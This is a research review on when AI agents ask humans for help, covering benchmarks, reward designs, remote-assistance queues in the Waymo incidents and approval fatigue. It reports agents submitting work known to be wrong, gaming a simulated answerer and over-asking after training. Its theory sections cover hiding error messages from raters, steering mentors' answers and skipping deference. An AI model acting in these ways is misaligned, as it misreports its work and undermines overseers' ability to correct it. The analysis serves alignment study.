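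The next table compares agents that received all the information at the start with agents that had to ask for it. The success rates are pass@3, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | SQL: full information | SQL: must ask | SQL: Ask-F1 | Software: full information | Software: must ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
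| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The paper's headline range of 4–24% for agents that must ask combines the two domains, so it doesn't show how much worse the agents did on software. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common programming patterns that they fill in missing details with the usual choice instead of treating them as missing.

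Even fairly high recall leads to many failures. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each gap, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on the database tasks, and a task has four gaps. If the chances are independent, the agent resolves all four in 14% of attempts. It does so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's actual success rate of 39.3%.

The agents went wrong in different ways. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only one question or so per database task. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but just 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted work despite clear evidence that it was wrong. Elfeki and colleagues report that this happened in 45% of the failures in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up, but that figure comes from 20 database runs without the ask tool. With the tool, the figure was 40%, or eight runs out of 20.

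### Newer models and firmer instructions

Agents have improved quickly since the benchmark appeared in April 2026. On the leaderboard that Elfeki and colleagues maintain, the top scores on 5 December 2026 were 79.7% for Muse Wonder 1.0, 77.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 76.0% for Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. These figures appear to be pass@3 across both domains.

Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, without explanation. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper. Even by the leaderboard's figures, the best Claude score has doubled. The leaderboard doesn't list scores with full information, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains for the newest models, or how much of the improvement comes from better general ability and how much from training on tasks like these, 200 of which are public.

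Some of the early failures had a simpler fix than training. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code, which give a model their own instructions and tools. With the default settings, the agents rarely asked questions. The researchers then added the ask_human tool and told the agents firmly that they would fail unless they asked. In Codex, running GPT-5.5, questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7 per attempt and pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%. The model had not changed, so its first score had greatly understated its ability to find gaps.

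The same approach raised Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, only from 3% to 15%. A rule against inferring missing details from existing code worked better for that agent. Trinh and colleagues found that the same instruction could help one tool and make another worse. Instructions require far fewer resources than training, but developers have to tune them separately for each system.

### Rewarding useful questions

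Elfeki and colleagues also used the benchmark to train a model, Qwen3 32B, by reinforcement learning. They ran separate experiments for database and software tasks, each with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing. The agent earned 0.3 for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned the share of gaps it had asked about:

$$\text{reward}=0.3\,n_{\text{useful}}-0.1\,n_{\text{useless}}+\frac{\text{gaps found}}{\text{gaps in the task}}.$$

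In a task with four gaps, an agent that finds them all with four questions scores 2.2. If it also asks 12 useless questions, it scores 1.0, and if it never asks, it scores zero. Each useful question adds 0.55 in total, because it also adds a quarter to the final share. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. That threshold is low, but it still discourages indiscriminate asking. The agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five would score −2.6.

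This reward does not depend on whether the agent completes the task, but completion rates also rose. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the work, reports Ask-F1 gains of 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Models trained in one domain also improved in the other, though by less.

An agent that had practised only on databases asked better questions about software. This transfer matters because it involves a distribution shift. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

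The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Both domains use the same ask tool, and every task has three to five gaps, so a model could improve in both by learning that there is always something to ask and that narrow questions work better with the tool. Training would also need to include tasks with complete instructions, where the model should ask nothing. The test sets were so small that each task counted for more than three percentage points of the success rate.

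### What other methods reward

Other researchers have used different rewards. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASK-TO-ACT, a task in which a simulated household robot has to find out which of several similar objects a user wants. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) introduces AskBench, which removes details from exam-style questions or adds false claims to them. In *InquireMobile*, Ai, Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a phone-operating agent to check with its user before steps such as making a payment or deleting a file.

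| | What the reward depends on | Who answers during training |
|---|---|---|
| Elfeki and colleagues | Whether each question targets a gap, and the share of gaps found | A language model with a list of the gaps |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | Success, intermediate steps, and useful questions within a budget | A language model that knows which object the user wants |
| Zhao and colleagues | Asking about the missing details first, then answering correctly | A language model with the original question |
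| Ai and colleagues | Matching the action and wording in a human-approved example | Nobody |

Rewarding only success can fail to teach an agent to ask for information it needs. In ASK-TO-ACT, a robot rewarded only for finishing the task asked no questions and succeeded in 0% of tests in unfamiliar rooms. Adding rewards for steps such as picking up the right object raised success to 34.9%, and adding rewards for useful questions raised it to 89.8%. A robot that starts by acting almost at random very rarely asks the right questions and then fetches the right object, so a reward for success alone gives it almost nothing to learn from. This is a problem of exploration and doesn't mean that success is the wrong goal.

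The robot still asked 2.6 times as many questions as it needed. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed up to four extra questions without a penalty, the robot succeeded even more often but also asked more questions. A designer can therefore adjust this allowance to balance success against the number of questions.

In AskBench, an agent loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that covers none of the missing details. It earns 0.8 for a question that covers some of them and 1 for one that covers them all. A correct final answer earns another point, and a wrong one loses a point. Training on these scores raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on questions with missing details from 33.2% to 61.5%. The model gave 67.9% of its answers after obtaining every missing detail, up from 21.4% before training.

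Accuracy is a weaker sign of how well a model asks for missing details here than in HiL-Bench, because the model can often guess the answer without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of these questions correctly but obtained all the missing details in only 12.4% of cases.

AskBench training also shows that a model can become less likely to answer clear requests directly when every training task has a gap. On a separate set of clear requests, the original model always answered directly, but the trained model did so only 62.5% of the time. This test probably included just eight clear requests, because all its scores are multiples of one eighth. A second version, trained to correct false claims, asked a redundant question in 46.3% of conversations about such claims.

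The reward formula may have contributed to this. As printed, it subtracts 2 points for any answer before the last permitted turn, even if the user has already supplied everything the agent needs. It would subtract at most 0.8 points for a redundant question, so the agent would score higher if it kept asking.

The phone agent learned from human judgements of when to ask. Annotators marked 975 screenshots that called for the user's involvement, then checked and corrected questions drafted by GPT-4o. Training rewarded the agent for calling the user on those screens and for wording its questions like the annotators' versions. The trained agent made the right request at the right time in 52.6% of tests, compared with 5.8% for the best earlier system. The agent completed only 7.9% of the tasks, partly because it often pressed the wrong part of the screen.

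Rewarding an agent for matching example questions has an advantage when the agent needs permission more than information. Asking the user to confirm a payment may leave the outcome unchanged nine times out of ten, so an agent rewarded only for completing the task might learn to stop asking. But the reward is based on wording, so a good question phrased differently from the example scores lower. The reward also doesn't account for what the user's reply would have changed.

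### Putting a price on questions

Several methods try to weigh asking against acting more directly. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It reports that this helped agents using tools such as booking systems succeed more often, with very few extra exchanges. This reward doesn't need a complete list of good questions, but it can favour a question whose answer would not change what the agent does.

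He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, trained a household robot to ask when it is unsure what a person is doing or needs. It remembers the answers, so a question on Monday may save one on Tuesday. They judge it by

$$U=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\text{ask rate}},$$

where the ask rate is the number of questions per step. On this measure, questions are expensive. A robot that is right 60% of the time without asking scores 0.6. If it asked at every step and was right 90% of the time, it would score only 0.45. One further question improves the score only if it raises the chance of helping correctly by more than the current value of $U$. For this robot, that is 60 percentage points, and the price rises as the robot gets better. He and colleagues report that asking improved both accuracy and $U$ compared with robots that never ask, so in their tests the questions were worth even this price.

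In *Knowing When to Ask*, Gao, Kang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate asking on the same scale as each available action. The models classified goods for customs by repeatedly choosing a branch in a tree of 30,000 categories. A model asks if no branch looks right, but it may also ask when it rates one branch highest and some doubt remains. As the second kind of question became more common, the share of questions followed by a correct next choice rose from 50% to 74%. A shared scale makes the decision to ask visible at every step, but it depends on the model's own ratings, which may be overconfident.

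### Learning when to ask from recordings

In most of these methods, the agent asks thousands of questions during training, which is practical only if a program answers them. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, collect the help once and reuse it. They let an agent attempt household tasks while help arrives at random moments, and record what happens with and without it. From these recordings they estimate, for each state, the chance of eventual success $p$ and the expected number of requests $M$ from then on. If success is worth 1 and each request costs $r$, then, leaving out discounting, the agent should ask when

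$$r<\frac{p_{\text{help}}-p_{\text{no help}}}{M_{\text{help}}-M_{\text{no help}}}.$$

Suppose that asking now raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% and the expected number of requests from 0.5 to 1.3. The ratio of these increases is 0.3 divided by 0.8, or 0.375, so the agent should ask if $r$ is below 0.375. Asking now adds less than one expected request because it may make a later one unnecessary.

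Designers can try different values of $r$ until the expected number of requests fits their budget. Each attempt takes minutes and needs no new help. They then train a language model on the resulting decisions so that it learns when to ask. The agent made about one request per task and did about as well as one that got help at every step, or roughly eight times per task.

Min and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which the agent asked for help whenever success looked unlikely. It worked for deciding whether to abandon a task, but not for choosing single steps to get help with. Help would make success look likely again, so the agent would take over, get into difficulty, and ask for help once more. In one example, the agent stayed stuck under this rule but succeeded when it asked for help at random moments.

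Offline data can therefore teach an agent when to ask for help, provided the recordings include such requests. Recordings of an agent working alone don't show how help would have changed the outcome. In these experiments, a stronger model or a search procedure provided the help. If people provided it instead, they would first have to help at random moments, including many when the agent didn't need it.

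### What simulated people leave untested

The simulated person in HiL-Bench knows the exact answer to every question the agent needs to ask. A real colleague may not have decided how quick a "quick" pit stop is, or may give the wrong figure. The simulated person also reveals nothing when asked a broad question, whereas a colleague asked whether the instructions are unclear might mention three problems. An agent trained this way may learn to ask narrower questions than people would like. ASK-TO-ACT is more restrictive, since the robot can ask only about an object's appearance, location or size, and the answer is always yes or no.

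An agent can also learn to exploit the simulator's weaknesses, as a policy exploits those of a reward model. When Elfeki and colleagues checked the model behind ask_human against human judgements, it recognised 91% of relevant questions and wrongly rejected the rest. An agent can therefore raise its score by learning which wording the tool accepts, without getting better at finding gaps. The same tool answered the agent in training and in testing, so a higher test score could reflect either kind of learning, or both. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by using one simulated user for training and a different one for testing.

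Poor answers are easier to study with a simulator, because researchers can deliberately make its answers worse. When Gao and colleagues did this in the customs task, accuracy fell by 18.8%, but the models' pattern of asking stayed much the same. The models had not learned to rely less on a source that had become less reliable. A person who answers an agent's questions all day may well become less reliable too.

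## The costs of asking and the quality of the answers

A person helping a deployed agent may have only a few seconds to answer, a limited view of the situation and other agents waiting, whereas someone comparing two recorded clips can pause without affecting the agent.

### Judging in batches and answering on call

Designers can collect comparisons in batches and check them before use. They can mix in pairs with known answers to find careless raters, and give the same pair to several people. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. The cost is also mostly fixed before deployment. Christiano and colleagues' labels would have cost the same even if a thousand copies of the policy had later been deployed.

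The cost of answering requests grows with the number of agents and the hours they work. For each request, somebody has to be available, know enough to answer, and reply before the situation changes. Designers can ask for a second opinion, but the agent then has to wait for both people to reply.

### Staffing a fleet

Let $N$ be the number of agents, $f$ the number of decisions each makes per minute, $a$ the ask rate and $m$ the minutes a person needs per answer. The average number of people busy answering is

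$$W=N\,f\,a\,m.$$

Suppose 3,000 vehicles each make one decision a second and ask for help on one decision in a thousand, or about once every 17 minutes. If an answer takes half a minute, $W$ is $3{,}000\times60\times0.001\times0.5=90$. At an ask rate of 10%, each vehicle would have a new question every ten seconds, faster than one person could answer them, so it would be simpler to give each vehicle a driver.

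Ninety people would not be enough, because requests arrive irregularly and a queue that builds up in a busy minute would not reliably clear. With 100 people, a standard queueing formula predicts that about one request in five has to wait, and that the average wait for those requests is three seconds.

That calculation assumes that the vehicles ask independently. But agents tend to ask when something is unfamiliar, and an unfamiliar event can affect many of them at once. Suppose one such event triples the ask rate across the fleet. The vehicles would send 540 requests a minute, but 100 people can answer only 200. Vehicles send no new requests while they wait, so the queue stops growing once those still moving send 200 requests a minute in total. At that point about 1,900 of the 3,000 vehicles are stopped, and each waits more than nine minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff or halving the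 ask rate would reduce the number stopped to about 780.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above the usual volume and answers slowed down, which left some cars stopped at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

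The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

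The cars could handle most of these intersections. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and describes the confirmation requests as a precaution from early deployment. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert interviewed by Fortune (2025), saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some stopped cars were also blocking others. Answering such requests one at a time may not clear a jam, because one car may have to move before another can.

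Waymo's main technical fixes were an alert for surges in questions about dead signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region gives every car there information it would otherwise have to ask for. This works a little like Plaut and colleagues' store of answers, except that the whole fleet shares it.

Waymo's cars can't be using much human help in normal conditions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, that is at most 1.8 minutes of human attention per ride. By the end of November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). How often the cars actually ask for help is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the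 Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies his staff asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

The same report raises concerns about network delay, which averages between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds each way at most of the companies that gave figures. That delay matters if a person is reacting to moving traffic, but in the power cut the problem was the queue for a human answer. Several companies said their cars usually pull over if they can't reach an assistant in time, which is a sensible default as long as the car can find somewhere to stop without help.

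### How often a coding agent asks

A programming agent can usually wait for an answer without endangering anyone, but its user has to notice the question and come back to the task. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops to ask for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request, 12% to get missing credentials or access, and 11% to get approval.

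The most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. The agent had not stopped to request this help. This suggests that an ask action doesn't replace a person watching, although the agent might have asked about some of these points later.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. The interruption rate fits that explanation, but it doesn't show whether people stepped in soon enough. Claude classified the reasons for stopping. Anthropic also warns that the agent may ask unnecessary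 questions or stop at the wrong moments.

### Approval by habit

If an agent asks for permission too often, people may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most commands are probably safe.

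Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers had less reason to be careful than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but knowing that they were being evaluated should have made them more careful.

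An approval gives the agent almost no information if users also approve most dangerous commands. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the user approves 86.4% of dangerous commands and 99% of safe ones. An approval lowers the chance of danger only to 0.87%. With the same approval rates, if one command in a thousand is dangerous, people have to answer about 7,400 requests to stop one dangerous command.

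Anthropic responded by having an automated classifier review each action first. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its accuracy did not fall as sessions got longer. When it blocks something, Claude Code looks for a safer method or asks the user. If such a filter referred one command in 50 to a person, and those included 89% of the dangerous ones, people would answer about 165 requests for each dangerous command they stopped, even if they were no more attentive than before.

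Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in these results. It also found that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. However, users often chose the mode themselves, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

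### When the mentor is wrong

A mentor can also make an agent's behaviour worse. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an example. In January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

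The car would have done better to stay where it was. Waymo says its cars can reject advice, and the other companies gave Senator Markey's office similar assurances. But an agent that asks because it is unsure may not be able to tell when the answer is wrong.

The car can at least weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are active, and its assistants are right 95% of the time. After one "No", the probability that the signals are active is still 32%, which is far too high for the car to proceed. After a second "No" from someone who judged independently, it falls to 2.4%. Asking for a second opinion does little harm when the car has already stopped safely, but it would have made the queue longer during the power cut.

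### Raters who see only part of the behaviour

Independent second opinions correct careless mistakes, but they don't help if everybody lacks the same information. This problem affects comparisons as much as answers in deployment. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or concealed a failed installation.

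Suppose a successful installation is worth 5, leaving the system alone 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because it is harder to repair. A rater who sees neither a successful installation nor an error message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the system was left alone, and so values the result at $0.9\times0-0.1\times6=-0.6$. Comparisons will therefore favour the hidden failure over the visible one. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that hides its errors appears to average 2.2 but really averages −0.5, which is worse than the average of 0 for an assistant that shows them.

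In general, the reward model learns the return that the rater believes in,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim B(\cdot\mid o(s))}\big[G(s')\big],$$

where $s$ is what happened, $o(s)$ is the part the rater saw, $B$ is the rater's belief about what might have happened, and $G$ is the true return. Lang and colleagues consider a policy that maximises $G_{\text{obs}}$ but is not the best policy by the true return. They prove that, compared with the best policy, it must show *deceptive inflation*, *overjustification* or both. Deceptive inflation makes people overestimate the result more, and overjustification spends effort on correcting their underestimates at the expense of the task.

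In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification to the interviewer, Filan, with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation, and carrying the broom through the living room just so that his parents see it is overjustification. The theorem does not require the agent to reason about anyone's beliefs, since training can select such behaviour by trial and error.

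Lang and colleagues also show that designers can sometimes recover the true return from the same comparisons if they know exactly how raters form beliefs about what they can't see. In other cases, the comparisons leave an ambiguity that more data can't remove. Showing raters more is often easier than modelling their beliefs. When behaviour is recorded, designers have time to give raters the full logs, a replay and an expert to consult, whereas a remote assistant has only the information that arrives before they have to answer.

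### When an agent has reason not to defer

Even an agent with exactly the same goal as its mentor may do better by not always asking. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study an assistant that can act, switch itself off or wait for a person's permission. In the original version of this game, the person knows everything relevant, and an assistant that is unsure whether its action would help always does best to wait. In their version, each side can have information that the other lacks.

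In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it wrote is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

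If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Giving permission is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the person gives it only with version 2.0. The average over all cases is then 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. Running legacy code yields 1 on average. When the assistant waits, the person can infer that the code is modern and allow it only on version 2.0, so modern code yields 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does better.

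The gain comes from information that the person lacks, so better communication can restore deference. If the assistant could report the type of code, the person could make the right choice in every case and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always leave the decision to the person if it can pass on everything it has observed, or if it has no useful information that the person lacks. In some games, however, giving the person more information or allowing a limited message makes the assistant defer less often when both sides play as well as possible.

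These results assume that the two sides share a goal and that asking is free. Designers who doubt the first assumption might still prefer an assistant that always waits, and accept the loss of 0.75 points. The assistant that acts alone on legacy code would do as much damage as any other if it misunderstood which files to delete.

### Answers that an agent can influence

An agent that learns its goal from the mentor's answers may gain by influencing them. A forum post, *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, calls a learning process biased if the agent's choice of policy changes the average probability that the agent ends up with a given reward function. An agent with a biased learning process may choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering.

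A commenter on the post gives an example in which designers try to make an agent ask before acting by ensuring that asking first always earns 2 points more. The agent is deciding whether to give somebody heroin. If it does so without asking, the person looks ecstatic, and the agent concludes that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first would have been worth 7. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent concludes that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking scores higher in both cases, but the agent compares the 5 it would get by acting with the 1 it would get by asking, so it gives the person heroin.

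The commenter suggests that the agent should choose using its current estimate of the reward function and update that estimate only afterwards. If the two conclusions are equally likely, asking is then worth 4 on average and acting is worth 2, so the agent asks. But such an agent doesn't plan to use what it learns, so it would ignore the value of information that normally makes asking worthwhile.

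Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) develop the objection formally in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the first parent it asks recommends. Being a banker earns 10 points and being a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so loses it a point under both goals, because 9 is still more than 1.

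In a small grid world, they also found an agent that refused to ask. Both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent could predict this. But its rules gave each career a probability of one half unless it asked, so it went straight to the banker's money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the correct reward function it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9.

Defenders of assistance games reply that the agent should treat what the person wants as a fixed but unknown fact, θ, and treat answers as evidence about it. For any action $a$ and possible answers $y$, Bayes' rule then gives

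$$\sum_y P(y\mid a)\,P(\theta\mid y,a)=P(\theta).$$

The agent's probability for each goal, averaged over the answers it expects, stays the same whatever it does. It can learn more by asking a better question, but it can't expect to make a convenient goal more probable. A mother who says "banker" regardless of which career is right provides no evidence, so the child has no reason to ask her. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable* and prove that it rules out this kind of steering.

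In the heroin example, the reply works if the agent's model of people is right. Suppose the agent starts with a 5% probability that the person wants the drug. If it knows that almost anyone would look ecstatic after taking heroin, the look is no evidence that the person wanted it, and the probability stays at 5%. But if its rule for interpreting people assumes that only 5% of those who didn't want the drug would look ecstatic, the same look raises the probability to 51%. An agent that predicts the look accurately but interprets it by this rule can again gain by producing it.

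The reply also assumes that what people want stays the same. A drug or a persuasive argument can change it, and the designers then have to decide whether the earlier or the later preference counts. Armstrong and colleagues show why timing matters with the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise what somebody wrote an hour ago can't affect the contents, while one told to maximise what the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own reward function. Comparisons that people finish before the agent starts to act are like the first case, and answers given during deployment are like the second if the agent treats them as defining its goal.

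A proposed fix is to have the agent maximise the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed a fixed default policy. In the grid world, the default was to go to the mother, so the agent's goal became whatever she would say. This removes the incentive to influence her, but the agent may have to act on its prediction of an answer she never gives.
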